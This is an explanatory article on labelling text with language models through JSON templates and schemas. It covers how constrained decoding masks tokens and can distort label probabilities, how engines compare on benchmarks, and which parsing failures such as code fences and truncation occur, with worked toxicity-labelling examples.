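# JSON output templates for labelling with language models: coverage, parsing failures and accuracy

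## Labelling text with a JSON template

Labelling means assigning each item in a set to one of several defined categories, or giving it a score. Social scientists also call it annotation or coding, and for a long time they did it by hand, with trained assistants reading speeches, news stories or survey answers and writing down a category for each. Since about 2023, many researchers and software developers have used large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to do this instead. These models normally answer in prose, but a dataset needs one category in one column. The researcher therefore gives the model a template with a few named fields, the model fills them in using JSON, a plain-text data format, and a short program extracts the label.

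Much of this labelling produces research data. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) mentions content analysis, measuring sentiment and studying how news stories frame events. Labels also serve as training data. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Törnberg, 2024) suggests that researchers with very large collections use a language model to label part of the material, then train on those labels a smaller, faster model that runs on an ordinary laptop. Developers also use language models to judge the output of other models (LLM-as-a-judge). For *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark errors in machine translations, among other tasks, and compared their marks with those of human annotators.

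### From a comment to a row in a table

Suppose a researcher has ten thousand comments from a web forum and wants each one labelled toxic, not toxic or unclear. The comments, or items, are stored in a file with one row per comment. Each row includes an identifier so that every label can be matched to its comment.

The category definitions come next. Here "toxic" might mean a comment that insults, threatens or demeans a person or group, and "unclear" a comment that cannot be classified without the surrounding conversation. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend adding to each definition the signals for and against the category. For example, a mocking nickname would be a signal for "toxic", and criticism of an argument would be a signal against it. Their script also has room for a yes-or-no question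 to separate two similar categories.

The definitions go into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Most systems divide the prompt into a system prompt, which holds the instructions and stays the same throughout the run, and a user prompt, which holds the comment to label. A short loop sends the requests, usually one per comment.

The model produces its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Fang and colleagues compare this with logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, but with thousands of possible outcomes. The researcher therefore gets a likely continuation of the prompt, which may not be the correct label.

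A parser, sometimes a single line of code, then turns the returned text into values a program can use. The loop writes each label into a table beside the comment's identifier, and after ten thousand rounds the dataset is complete. To measure how accurate the labels are, the researcher needs gold labels, which are labels taken as correct, usually because people who know the subject assigned them to a few hundred of the comments.

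### The same answer in prose and in JSON

One of the forum comments reads: "Well done, genius. Only took you three tries to read the map." Asked in plain words whether it is toxic, a model might reply:

> The comment is sarcastic and mocks the other user's competence. I find it hard to be certain without the rest of the thread, since the two might be friends, and some readers would call it not toxic. I lean towards calling it mildly toxic.

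A person reads this and writes down "toxic", but a program has more trouble. If it searches for "toxic", it finds two matches, one of them inside "not toxic". If it searches for "not toxic" first, it records the wrong label. Fang and colleagues describe the same problem with a score from 0 to 2, where the model may answer "two" or "this conversation scores a 2". Rules for each variant take time to write, and any rule can produce the wrong result.

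With a template of two fields, the answer could look like this:

```json
{
  "reason": "Sarcastic praise that mocks the other user's competence.",
  "label": "toxic"
}
```

The curly brackets enclose a JSON object, which is a set of named fields, each with a value. The parser reads only the "label" field, so the hesitation about friends can still go in the "reason" field.

A JSON schema sets down in machine-readable form what such an object may contain. For the forum comments it could be:

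```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": { "type": "string" },
    "label": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["toxic", "not toxic", "unclear"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["reason", "label"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Both fields must be present and hold text (a "string"), and no other fields may appear. The most important line for labelling is "enum", which JSON Schema's *Enumerated and constant values* defines as a finite set of acceptable values. Without it, any text would pass as a label.

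*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a standard still in draft, describes a schema as a rule that sorts all possible JSON documents into those inside a set and those outside it. A program called a validator applies the rule. It accepts the object above and would reject one whose label was "mildly toxic". It has no access to the forum comment, so it would also accept "not toxic", even if that label were wrong.

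### Ways to obtain JSON

The simplest way to get labels as JSON is to describe the fields in the prompt, often with an empty example. The model usually follows the template, but the prompt does not guarantee it. *Structured outputs*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists errors that can still occur after careful prompting, including invalid syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types.

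JSON mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, makes the output valid JSON but does not enforce particular fields. For example, it would allow the answer `{"toxicity": "high"}` whatever fields the template specifies. The prompt must still ask for JSON. Otherwise, according to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the model may produce blank space until it reaches its length limit.

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing by blocking every token that would break it. OpenAI offered this to developers in August 2024 (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025 and a general release in February 2026 (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025). Researchers who run open models locally can do the same with free software.

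In two-step labelling, the model first answers in free-form prose, and a second call converts that answer into JSON. This requires an extra request per item.

A labelling project may have to mix these methods. Kasner and colleagues used constrained decoding wherever a model supported it. For the reasoning models that did not support it, they removed the part of the raw answer marked as thinking and kept the last valid JSON object in the rest.

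### Readable, permitted, correct

People often say that a template "works" when they could mean any of three things. The parser may be able to read the output, the output may fit the schema, or the label may be right. Here are four possible outputs for the comment about the map, supposing that its gold label is "toxic":

| Output | Readable? | Fits the schema? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"reason": "Sarcastic praise that mo` | no | no | no label |
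| `{"reason": "Sarcastic praise.", "label": "mildly toxic"}` | yes | no | no permitted label |
| `{"reason": "Praise for a user.", "label": "not toxic"}` | yes | yes | no |
| `{"reason": "Sarcastic praise.", "label": "toxic"}` | yes | yes | yes |

The first two rows are both parsing failures, because the program doesn't get a permitted label in either case, but they need different remedies. *HUGO-CS* (2026) used a language model to extract a dataset of experiments on a metal-coating process from research articles. The output for 37 articles could not be read as JSON, and people had to label those articles by hand. Other outputs were readable but had missing or unexpected fields. Automatically matching each misnamed field to the closest name in the schema repaired the output for 36 articles, but another 40 articles still needed relabelling.

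The second kind of failure is also easier to miss. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) tested 26 models with JSON mode switched on. Python's parser raised an error when the JSON was broken, but when a model wrote the field name "datamodellename" instead of the expected "datamodelname", the program recorded an empty value without raising an error.

Constrained decoding prevents most coverage and parsing failures. OpenAI warns, however, that a model may refuse a request for safety reasons, in which case the reply may not follow the schema, and that an answer may reach the length limit before the JSON is complete. Toxic comments could well trigger refusals. Constrained decoding also doesn't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI says that output that fits the schema "can still contain mistakes", and that the model will try to fill in the schema even when the input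 is unrelated to it. A forum comment containing only a web link would therefore still get a label, which is one good reason to include "unclear" in the list.

Coverage is the share of all items that end up with a permitted label. "Unclear" is a permitted label in the running example, so a comment marked unclear counts towards coverage, while a comment with a truncated answer does not.

Accuracy can be measured in two ways. Accuracy on parsed items is the number of correct labels divided by the number of items that received a label. Accuracy on all items is the number of correct labels divided by the total number of items, so unlabelled items count as wrong. The two are equal when coverage is complete. When it is incomplete, accuracy on all items is lower, unless no label is correct. A model whose answers can be parsed only for the easy comments can score high on the first measure and low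 on the second.

Published results do not always treat answers without a valid label the same way in every metric. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models judge pieces of formal mathematics as aligned or misaligned, keeps these answers in the denominator of accuracy but excludes them from precision (the share of flagged items that deserved the flag) and recall (the share of items deserving a flag that got one). Both choices are defensible and openly stated, but they mean that accuracy covers a different set of items from precision and recall.

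Neither version of accuracy is enough when one category dominates, as "not toxic" does on most forums. Törnberg points out that if 90% of the items belong to one category, a model that puts every item in it is 90% accurate. Many researchers therefore report a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are near 0 for agreement no better than chance.

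### What the annotation guides advise

Törnberg's guide is an early recommendation of JSON for labelling text. He advises researchers to request JSON when the answer should contain several pieces of information, because it is easy to parse and familiar to language models. He also tells them to list the options and include "I don't know", so that the model does not have to pick at random when it is uncertain. His sample prompt asks whether a Twitter message contains misinformation about the 2020 US election. It requests two JSON fields, one with the value Yes, No or Uncertain and one with a brief justification, and nothing besides the prompt enforces this format.

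Two years later Fang and colleagues recommend enforcing a schema. In their running example, a model reads a conversation between a student and a simple chatbot and scores how specific the student's study goal is. Their schema has an integer score from 0 to 2 and an optional text field for the reasoning. The accompanying Python code declares the score as an integer but gives the range only in the field's written description, so a score of 7 would pass the type check. An enum with the values 0, 1 and 2 would reject such scores.

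The guides differ over how much structure a single label needs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reserves JSON schemas, with enums or numerical ranges, for tasks with several fields. For one label, it recommends restricting the model to a single token, such as A or B, which leaves nothing to parse but no room for written reasoning. It treats any rationale as a note that does not override the label, and it advises allowing a "cannot judge" answer. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera do use JSON for a single label. Their standard script ends by requesting an object with the label and a confidence of high, medium or low, and suggests forbidding any other text. It has no option to abstain, so a comment that is hard to classify would get a label with low confidence unless the researcher added "unclear" as a category.

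The templates also differ in where they put the explanation. It comes after the label in Törnberg's sample prompt and in the code of Fang and colleagues, whereas Kasner and colleagues had the model write it first. Since a model produces its answer from left to right, an explanation that comes after the label cannot have influenced it.

These guides recommend JSON mostly for practical reasons: less parsing, fewer useless answers and cleaner tables. Those are good reasons, but they concern coverage and parsing, and on some tasks the required format can itself lower accuracy. A worked example in Fang and colleagues shows that complete coverage doesn't guarantee accurate labels. They compared the model's structured scores for ten conversations with those of human experts. All ten scores were integers within the permitted range, so coverage was complete, but only three were right. The other seven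 were each one point too high, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.222. The reasoning field helped to explain the errors. In one wrong case, the model had praised the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", when the experts were scoring only whether it was specific. The researchers eventually raised alpha to 0.894 by revising the instructions in the prompt.

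## How a decoder enforces a schema

Constrained decoding changes only how the decoder, the software that picks each token, chooses. The model and prompt can stay the same. With the forum schema enforced, a model that would otherwise label a comment "mildly toxic" has to produce one of the three permitted labels. Which one it produces depends on how the decoder redistributes the probability of "mildly" among the permitted tokens.

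### From schema to state machine

At each position, the decoder must check whether the text so far can still be extended into a JSON object that satisfies the schema. An ordinary validator can't do this, because it rejects every incomplete object. The program that enforces the schema, usually called an engine, therefore translates it into a form that makes this check possible.

For a flat template, a finite-state machine is enough. Each state is a position in the answer, and the arrows from it give the characters that may come next. The machine for the forum comments starts with an opening curly bracket, spells out the field name "reason", and then loops over almost any characters until a quotation mark closes the string. It then spells out "label" and splits into three branches, one for each value in the enum.

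Models produce tokens, however, and a single token can move the machine through several states. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) illustrates this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the machine rules out "A". After ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" can follow.

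Testing the whole vocabulary for allowed tokens at every step is slow when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or more. Willard and Louf's program does this work before generation by running every token through the machine from every state and storing which tokens each state allows. During generation, the decoder only looks up the current state, and the average lookup time does not grow with the vocabulary. They released the method in Outlines, an open-source library.

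Finite-state machines have trouble with nesting because they cannot keep track of arbitrarily many open brackets. An engine that handles nesting needs a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to each other and to themselves, and a stack that records which rules are still unfinished. The stack can grow without limit, so no program can prepare a list of allowed tokens for every possible stack. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar* that the stack matters for very few tokens. With a JSON grammar and the 128,000 tokens of Llama 3.1, the current position in the grammar was enough to decide whether a token was allowed for all but 1,134 tokens. Working out in advance what could follow each rule reduced that number to 120. XGrammar looks up the other tokens in a stored table while the graphics processor computes the model's next probabilities. The paper reports speed-ups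 of up to 100 times over earlier engines.

These two papers made constrained decoding practical, but they did not invent it. Dong and colleagues cite work from 2019 for the basic method.

Speed is now a small concern for labelling. A run uses the same schema for all ten thousand comments, so an engine that stores the prepared schema only has to prepare it once. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) timed several engines on an 8-billion-parameter model. Outlines typically took between 3 and 8 seconds to prepare a schema, while Guidance took about a hundredth of a second or less. Guidance was even faster than unconstrained generation, at 6 to 9 milliseconds per token against 15 to 17. It inserts text without running the model where the schema allows only one continuation, such as the field name "label" and its punctuation. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack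 Classification* (2026) describes another method that is nearly as fast overall as unconstrained decoding.

Engines can also leave part of an answer unconstrained. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write ordinary text until it produces a preset marker, and only then enforces a grammar. It is designed for agents that call many different tools, but a researcher could use it to let the model discuss a comment in prose before the JSON object begins.

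### Masking and rescaling

Once the engine knows which tokens are allowed, the decoder sets the probability of all the others to zero. This is called masking. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. Let *s* be everything the model has read and written so far, *P*(*t* | *s*) the model's probability for token *t*, and *A*(*s*) the set of allowed tokens. The masked probability of an allowed token is

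$$P_{\text{mask}}(t \mid s) = \frac{P(t \mid s)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{u \in A(s)} P(u \mid s)$$

and for every other token it is zero. *Z*(*s*) is the share of probability that the model had put on allowed tokens anyway. In practice the software sets the raw scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before it converts scores into probabilities, which has the same effect.

Take the sarcastic comment about the map again. Suppose that the model has written its reason and the opening quotation mark of the label, and that "toxic", "not" and "unclear" are each one token. The probabilities might be these:

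| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| toxic | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| not | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| unclear | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| mild | 0.30 | 0 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability *Z* of 0.60, so the decoder divides each token's probability by 0.60. If it picks "not", the only allowed next token is " toxic", which then gets a probability of 1 regardless of the probability the model assigned it. After a complete label, only the closing punctuation is allowed. In the "reason" field, nearly every token is allowed, so *Z* stays close to 1 and masking changes the probabilities very little.

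The decoder now spreads the 0.30 probability of "mild" over all three labels in proportion to their own probabilities. A person who read "mildly toxic" would have counted all of it as "toxic". The mask only checks characters against a grammar, so it cannot account for which permitted label is closest in meaning.

### Why rescaling at each step distorts the choice

Masking can also favour a label to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose a schema for labelling reviews permits only "neutral" and "very negative". For one review, the model assigns 0.4 to "neutral" and 0.6 to "very", and after "very" it assigns 0.9 to "positive" and 0.1 to "negative". A decoder that always picks the most probable permitted token outputs "very negative", although the model gives that label a probability of only 0.06.

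At the first step both tokens are allowed, so the mask changes nothing and the decoder picks "very" 60% of the time. After "very", the mask blocks "positive" and leaves only "negative". The label is therefore "very negative" in 60% of draws, although without the mask the model would usually have followed "very" with "positive".

The alternative is to look at complete answers, discard the invalid ones and rescale what remains. This is called conditioning on valid outputs:

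$$Q(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{v \in L} P(v)} \quad \text{for every } w \in L$$

where *L* is the set of valid outputs. "Neutral" has a probability of 0.4 and "very negative" has 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Together they have 0.46, so "very negative" gets 0.06 / 0.46, or about 13%.

| Complete answer | Model | Masking at each step | Conditioning on valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
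| very negative | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| very positive | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified what masking leaves out, which is the probability that the model, if unconstrained, would continue from a given beginning to a valid output. In the example, this probability is 1 for "neutral" and 0.1 for "very". If the decoder multiplied each token's probability by this number before rescaling, it would reproduce the right-hand column exactly, with 0.06 for "very" and 0.40 for "neutral". Masking in effect sets the number to 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however improbable.

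An experiment with Mixtral demonstrated the effect. When asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, the model complied about 90% of the time without a grammar. Under a grammar that accepted only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, the decoder picked 0 as the first digit about half the time, which left 00000 as the only possible output. Only about 30% of the strings generated under the grammar ended in 1.

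The same risk arises when a label begins the same way as a common answer that isn't on the list. On the forum comments, a model that is about to write "not sure" starts with "not", and the mask then forces "not toxic". Many researchers run models at temperature zero, where the decoder always picks the most probable token, but this removes only the randomness and leaves the distortion. In the review example, the decoder would pick "very" and record "very negative" every time, even though the model gives "neutral" more than six times the probability.

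Correcting this distortion in the general case takes a lot of computation. Letting the model write freely and discarding invalid answers until a valid one appears gives exactly the right proportions, but valid answers can be rare. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2 of 500 free outputs fitted its grammar for database test files. Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm, ASAp, that records how much probability the mask removed after each beginning and lowers that beginning's weight in later draws. In the review example, a single visit to "very" would be enough. On realistic grammars, according to the 2025 paper, ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. The paper's own method starts from a masked output, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, and accepts or rejects each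 new version according to the probability the model assigns it. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes another method, which extends a group of partial answers and periodically resamples them.

Labelling rarely needs any of this, because the list of valid answers is so short. Once the reason is written, a researcher with access to token probabilities can multiply the probabilities of each label's tokens, then divide each result by the total for all the labels. It is simpler to give every category a one-token code such as A, B or C. Almost nothing can then go wrong after the first token, so masking gives nearly the same result as conditioning.

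Even a value that the schema allows can come out wrong if the mask forces an unusual spelling. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" in a field for plain numbers. The engine blocks the comma, and the model, forced into an unfamiliar spelling, continues with one zero too many. *Lost in Space* (2025), a study of enforced formats for classification, suggests that this kind of problem is worse for small models. In the study, they produced more invalid output and were also more sensitive to the exact format, so the wording of the labels matters most for the models that most need enforcement.

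### When masking cannot lower accuracy

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues proved in *Constrained Decoding* that constrained decoding cannot make labels less accurate, despite these distortions, if the schema permits the right answer. The proof also requires the prompt, the model's reasoning and the required format to be the same with and without the mask.

The proof is short. Take one comment, and let *y*\* be its right answer in the required format, made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Expected accuracy on this comment is simply the probability that the decoder writes exactly these tokens. Without a mask, that is the product of the model's probabilities for them:

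$$P(y^*) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid s_i)$$

Here *s*ᵢ contains the prompt, the reasoning and the part of the answer already written. Because the schema permits the right answer, the mask never blocks any of its tokens. It only divides each probability by the *Z* at that step:

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z(s_1)\,Z(s_2)\cdots Z(s_n)} \geq P(y^*)$$

Every *Z* is a share of probability, greater than 0 and at most 1, so dividing by it can only raise the right answer's probability or leave it unchanged. The probability rises if the model gave some probability to a forbidden token at any point along the right answer. The average over all comments therefore also rises or stays the same.

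A similar argument works at temperature zero. If the decoder would write the right answer without a mask, each token in that answer is the most probable in the whole vocabulary, and so also the most probable among the allowed tokens. The decoder therefore writes the same answer with the mask.

The theorem does not conflict with the findings of Park and colleagues, because it compares masking with the unconstrained model. If the review in the earlier example is really neutral, accuracy is 0.40 with or without the mask. If it is really very negative, masking raises accuracy from 0.06 to 0.60. Masking never does worse than the unconstrained model. Conditioning on valid outputs would give an accuracy of 0.87 on the neutral review, but the theorem does not cover that method.

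It also depends on how one scores the unconstrained answers. Suppose a forum comment is toxic and the model's answer can begin in three ways, with probability 0.30 for "not toxic", 0.25 for "toxic" and 0.45 for a prose answer that concludes the comment is toxic. For simplicity, this example assumes each label is one token.

Under strict scoring, which accepts only a permitted label in the required format, the unconstrained model is right 25% of the time. Masking removes the prose answers and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.55, so the probability of "toxic" rises to 0.25 / 0.55, or about 0.45. Strict accuracy rises with it, which follows from the theorem. But a person who read the prose answers would count them as correct too, giving the unconstrained model an accuracy of 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. By that measure, masking lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

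| How the answer becomes a label | Coverage | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, strict parser | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| No mask, a person reads the prose | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Accuracy on parsed items is about 0.45 with or without the mask, so all of the gain under strict scoring comes from coverage. At temperature zero, if the prose answers in this example all begin with the same token, the unconstrained model always writes prose that a reader would take to mean "toxic", while the masked decoder always writes "not toxic".

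Nguyen and colleagues use strict scoring, which counts a correct JSON object as a failure if the model wraps it in a Markdown code fence, the markers that display text as code. They acknowledge that this may seem harsh, and argue that anyone who wants to accept such answers should write a schema that allows them. Their position is consistent, but most labelling scripts can remove a code fence in one line. A researcher whose script does this has a stronger baseline than the one in the theorem, and should expect a smaller gain from enforcement, or possibly a loss.

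The condition about reasoning matters just as much for a template with a "reason" field, because the proof takes the reasoning as given and considers only the final answer. If a request for JSON leads the model to reason more briefly or less well, its probability for the right label may already be lower when the decoder reaches the "label" field. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect of restricting the reasoning itself cannot be determined in general, and they attribute the accuracy gap between JSON and free-form reasoning in their experiments mainly to the prompt.

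The researcher controls the remaining condition, that the schema permits the right answer. This condition fails if the enum omits a category that some comments belong to. It also fails if the gold label is "non-toxic" but the enum value is "not toxic", unless the scoring program treats the two as equal.

The theorem shows that masking does not make a model less likely to give a correct answer that it would otherwise have given in the correct format. It leaves open whether asking for JSON is harmless, and whether an enforced label is better than one a careful reader would take from a free-form answer.

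### What an engine may leave unenforced

The proof also assumes that the engine enforces the schema as written, which real engines do not always do. For JSONSchemaBench, Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software. They tested four open-source engines and the services of OpenAI and Google on most of these schemas, and recorded how many each system accepted and how many led to valid output. The table shows results for schemas that describe function calls, which were among the easiest, and for schemas from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields.

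| System | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Large GitHub schemas: accepted | Large GitHub schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Google Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

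The open-source engines ran with a 1-billion-parameter model, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they do show different strategies. OpenAI and Google rejected many schemas but nearly always produced valid output for the ones they accepted. The open-source engines accepted more schemas and failed more often afterwards. Early rejection is better for a labelling project because the researcher can simplify the schema before the run begins.

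A forum template with two fields is much simpler by comparison. Geng and colleagues left GitHub schemas with fewer than ten fields out of their experiments because they were too easy. Individual features can still cause trouble, though. Outlines supported enums, for example, but often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process schemas that used them or certain other features, such as limits on list length.

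Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, and distinguished two kinds of error. An under-constrained engine lets through values that the schema forbids. XGrammar did this at least once in 38 categories, and Guidance in only one. An over-constrained engine blocks values that the schema allows. Llama.cpp did this in 18 categories, and Outlines in 16. For labelling, over-constraint is harder to detect. A validator catches a forbidden value afterwards, but if the engine blocked the right label, the output looks normal and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

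These measurements date from early 2025, and the systems have changed considerably since then. Anthropic had not yet released its structured outputs, and XGrammar-2 has since replaced its predecessor's parsing method. This table alone is therefore not enough to choose an engine today. It is safer to run the schema on the system that will be used and check that it can output every permitted label.

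An engine can enforce only the rules in the schema, and it may not support all of those. A researcher might want a "target" field to be filled in only when the label is "toxic". JSON Schema can express this with an if-then rule, but not every engine supports such rules. JSON Schema cannot require that a quotation in the "reason" field appear in the comment, or that the reason support the label. An object that describes the comment as a cruel insult but labels it "not toxic" is therefore valid. The researcher's program can check the quotation after parsing, but a person or a model has to check whether the reason supports the label.

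A mask also does not ensure that the model finishes the object before it reaches its length limit. When Nguyen and colleagues enforced JSON on a set of school mathematics problems, they could parse between 88.4% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model. Their 600-token limit for reasoning probably caused at least some of the failures.

OpenAI's service may return a refusal that does not follow the schema, whereas an engine on a researcher's own computer applies the schema to every answer. The answer has to start with a curly bracket, so the model cannot refuse in plain prose. It can still write "I cannot assess this content" in the "reason" field, but the mask then makes it choose a label. Searching the reasons for sentences like this is useful with a dataset of toxic comments, since the labels beside them may mean very little.

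### Models that only choose

If a program needs only a choice from a list, the model does not have to generate JSON. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that cannot write text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes it as a model for fast decisions that other software can use directly. A developer sends material such as a forum comment, along with one or more questions. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, a question can ask for an option from a list, a score on a rubric, or a number from 0 to 1 for whether a statement is true. For each forum comment, Jev would return "toxic", "not toxic" or "unclear", with a probability for each option and a confidence value.

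Enforcing the schema in the decoder removes the need for a parser and prevents malformed answers. It is also quick and cheap. Almeida gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of 4.2 cents per million input tokens. If each comment took one request of 300 tokens, including the category definitions, labelling ten thousand comments would cost about 13 cents.

The probabilities may be more useful to a researcher than the speed. TypeSafe AI trained Jev so that answers with higher confidence are right more often. If that holds for the researcher's comments, the researcher can send those with the least confident answers to a human annotator. A few hundred gold labels would be enough to check roughly whether it holds.

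Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that it cannot invent an option. As the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) points out in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, it can still pick the wrong one, as can any model with an enforced enum. Goedecke also argues that an ordinary language model can do much the same as Jev. The developer writes the beginning of the JSON object, up to the opening quotation mark of the answer, and has the model produce a single token from the permitted choices. He would have liked TypeSafe AI to compare Jev with this method instead of with models that had to write out a whole JSON object token by token.

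With both methods, the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Goedecke expects this to limit models like Jev to roughly the level of language models that answer without reasoning first. TypeSafe AI recommends asking questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and splitting up anything harder. A researcher could ask separately whether a comment insults someone, threatens someone or demeans a group, and combine the answers in code. This suits a definition of toxicity made up of clear parts, but it helps less with the sarcastic comment about the map, where the hard question is whether "Well done, genius" is an insult at all. There would also be no "reason" field to show how the model had read the comment.

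## Parsing failures and their repair

Many labelling scripts state the schema only in the prompt, because the model does not support constrained decoding or because the same script has to work with several models. The program then has to handle responses that may not be valid JSON or match the schema. Constrained decoding prevents most of these failures, but not those caused by truncation or refusals.

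### Eight kinds of failure

The table shows eight possible outputs for the comment "Well done, genius. Only took you three tries to read the map." The last column gives the result when a simple Python script parses each output as JSON and looks up the "label" field.

| Failure | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence | `` ```json {"reason": "Sarcastic praise.", "label": "toxic"} ``` `` | error |
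| Prose before the JSON | `Here is my assessment: {"reason": "Sarcastic praise.", "label": "toxic"}` | error |
| Truncation | `{"reason": "The comment praises the user for reading a map, but` | error |
| Restarted object | `{"reason": "The comm{"reason": "Sarcastic praise.", "label": "toxic"}` | error |
| Schema instead of an answer | `{"type": "object", "properties": {"label": {"type": "string"}}}` | no label |
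| Wrong field name | `{"reason": "Sarcastic praise.", "lable": "toxic"}` | no label |
| Label outside the enum | `{"reason": "Sarcastic praise.", "label": "mildly toxic"}` | "mildly toxic" |
| Empty object | `{}` | no label |

The upper four outputs raise an error, so the researcher knows about them. The lower four parse without an error. Three of them leave an empty cell in the dataset, and the other adds "mildly toxic" as a fourth category. A validator would catch all four of these.

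An output can have several faults, but the parser reports only the first. For example, if an answer is wrapped in a code fence and its label is outside the enum, parsing fails at the fence and the validator never checks the label.

### What the code fences hid

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gives the most detailed count of such failures, based on 3,997 attempts collected from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. Each model answered questions about general knowledge and company finances in three steps. It listed the people, places and organisations in the question, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer. Each step had its own schema, which was included in the prompt with an instruction to return only JSON and no code fences. Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, checked every output. If an output failed, the program sent the error message back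 to the model and asked again, up to three more times. Every output, including each retry, counts as one attempt.

Of the 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, or 28.2%. Verma's program assigned each failure to one main category:

| Main fault | Attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text longer than the schema allows | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong form | 126 | 11.2% |
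| Schema returned instead of an answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside a fixed list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Unreadable JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures and 640 of the 681 fenced outputs. Without it, the failure rate drops to 9.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 produced the other 41 fenced outputs, and the remaining seven models produced none. The 60.5% figure is therefore not evidence that language models in general tend to add fences.

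Models with similar failure rates also failed for different reasons. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini each failed in about 14% to 16% of attempts. GPT-4o mostly returned the schema, Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote too much text, and GPT-4o mini mostly wrote identifiers in the wrong form. The failure rate alone doesn't show which of these problems to fix.

A program can remove a fence by deleting the markers, but the output inside may still be invalid. Verma deleted the markers from all 681 fenced outputs and validated the contents, and only 48.0% passed. The other 354 had a further fault, which in 327 of them was mainly text that exceeded a length limit. A second fault appeared in 54.7% of Haiku's fenced outputs, but in only 4 of Sonnet 5's 41.

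Code fences delayed the feedback on length violations. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts came in a code fence, despite the instruction. The parser stopped at the opening backtick, so the model received an error message about invalid JSON that did not mention length. On the second attempt, 240 outputs passed and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt onwards, the fences were gone and every remaining failure was a length violation. In 24 cases the model used up all its attempts, and each time the first output had already exceeded the same length limit. In 23 of these cases, the model received the message about length only once, just before its last attempt.

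Verma suggests removing the fence before validating, so that the retry message reports the fault in the JSON itself. This would have changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages. It seems an obvious improvement, but Verma did not test whether it reduces failures.

Hidden faults can also distort a comparison of prompts. When Verma gave Haiku examples of correct and incorrect formatting, the share of attempts with a fence fell from 49.0% to 25.0%, but the share with a length violation as the main fault rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. It looks as if the new prompt had made the model wordier. Once the violations inside the fences are included, however, the shares are 37.8% and 36.9%. The excess text had been there all along. (The two groups of questions were not matched, so this says little about which prompt is better.)

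Labelling with a short template should cause fewer of these problems. The forum schema has no length limits, so most fenced answers would probably pass once the fence was removed. The three fields in Verma's schemas with fixed lists of values are the most like labels, and a value outside the list was the main fault in only 8 attempts.

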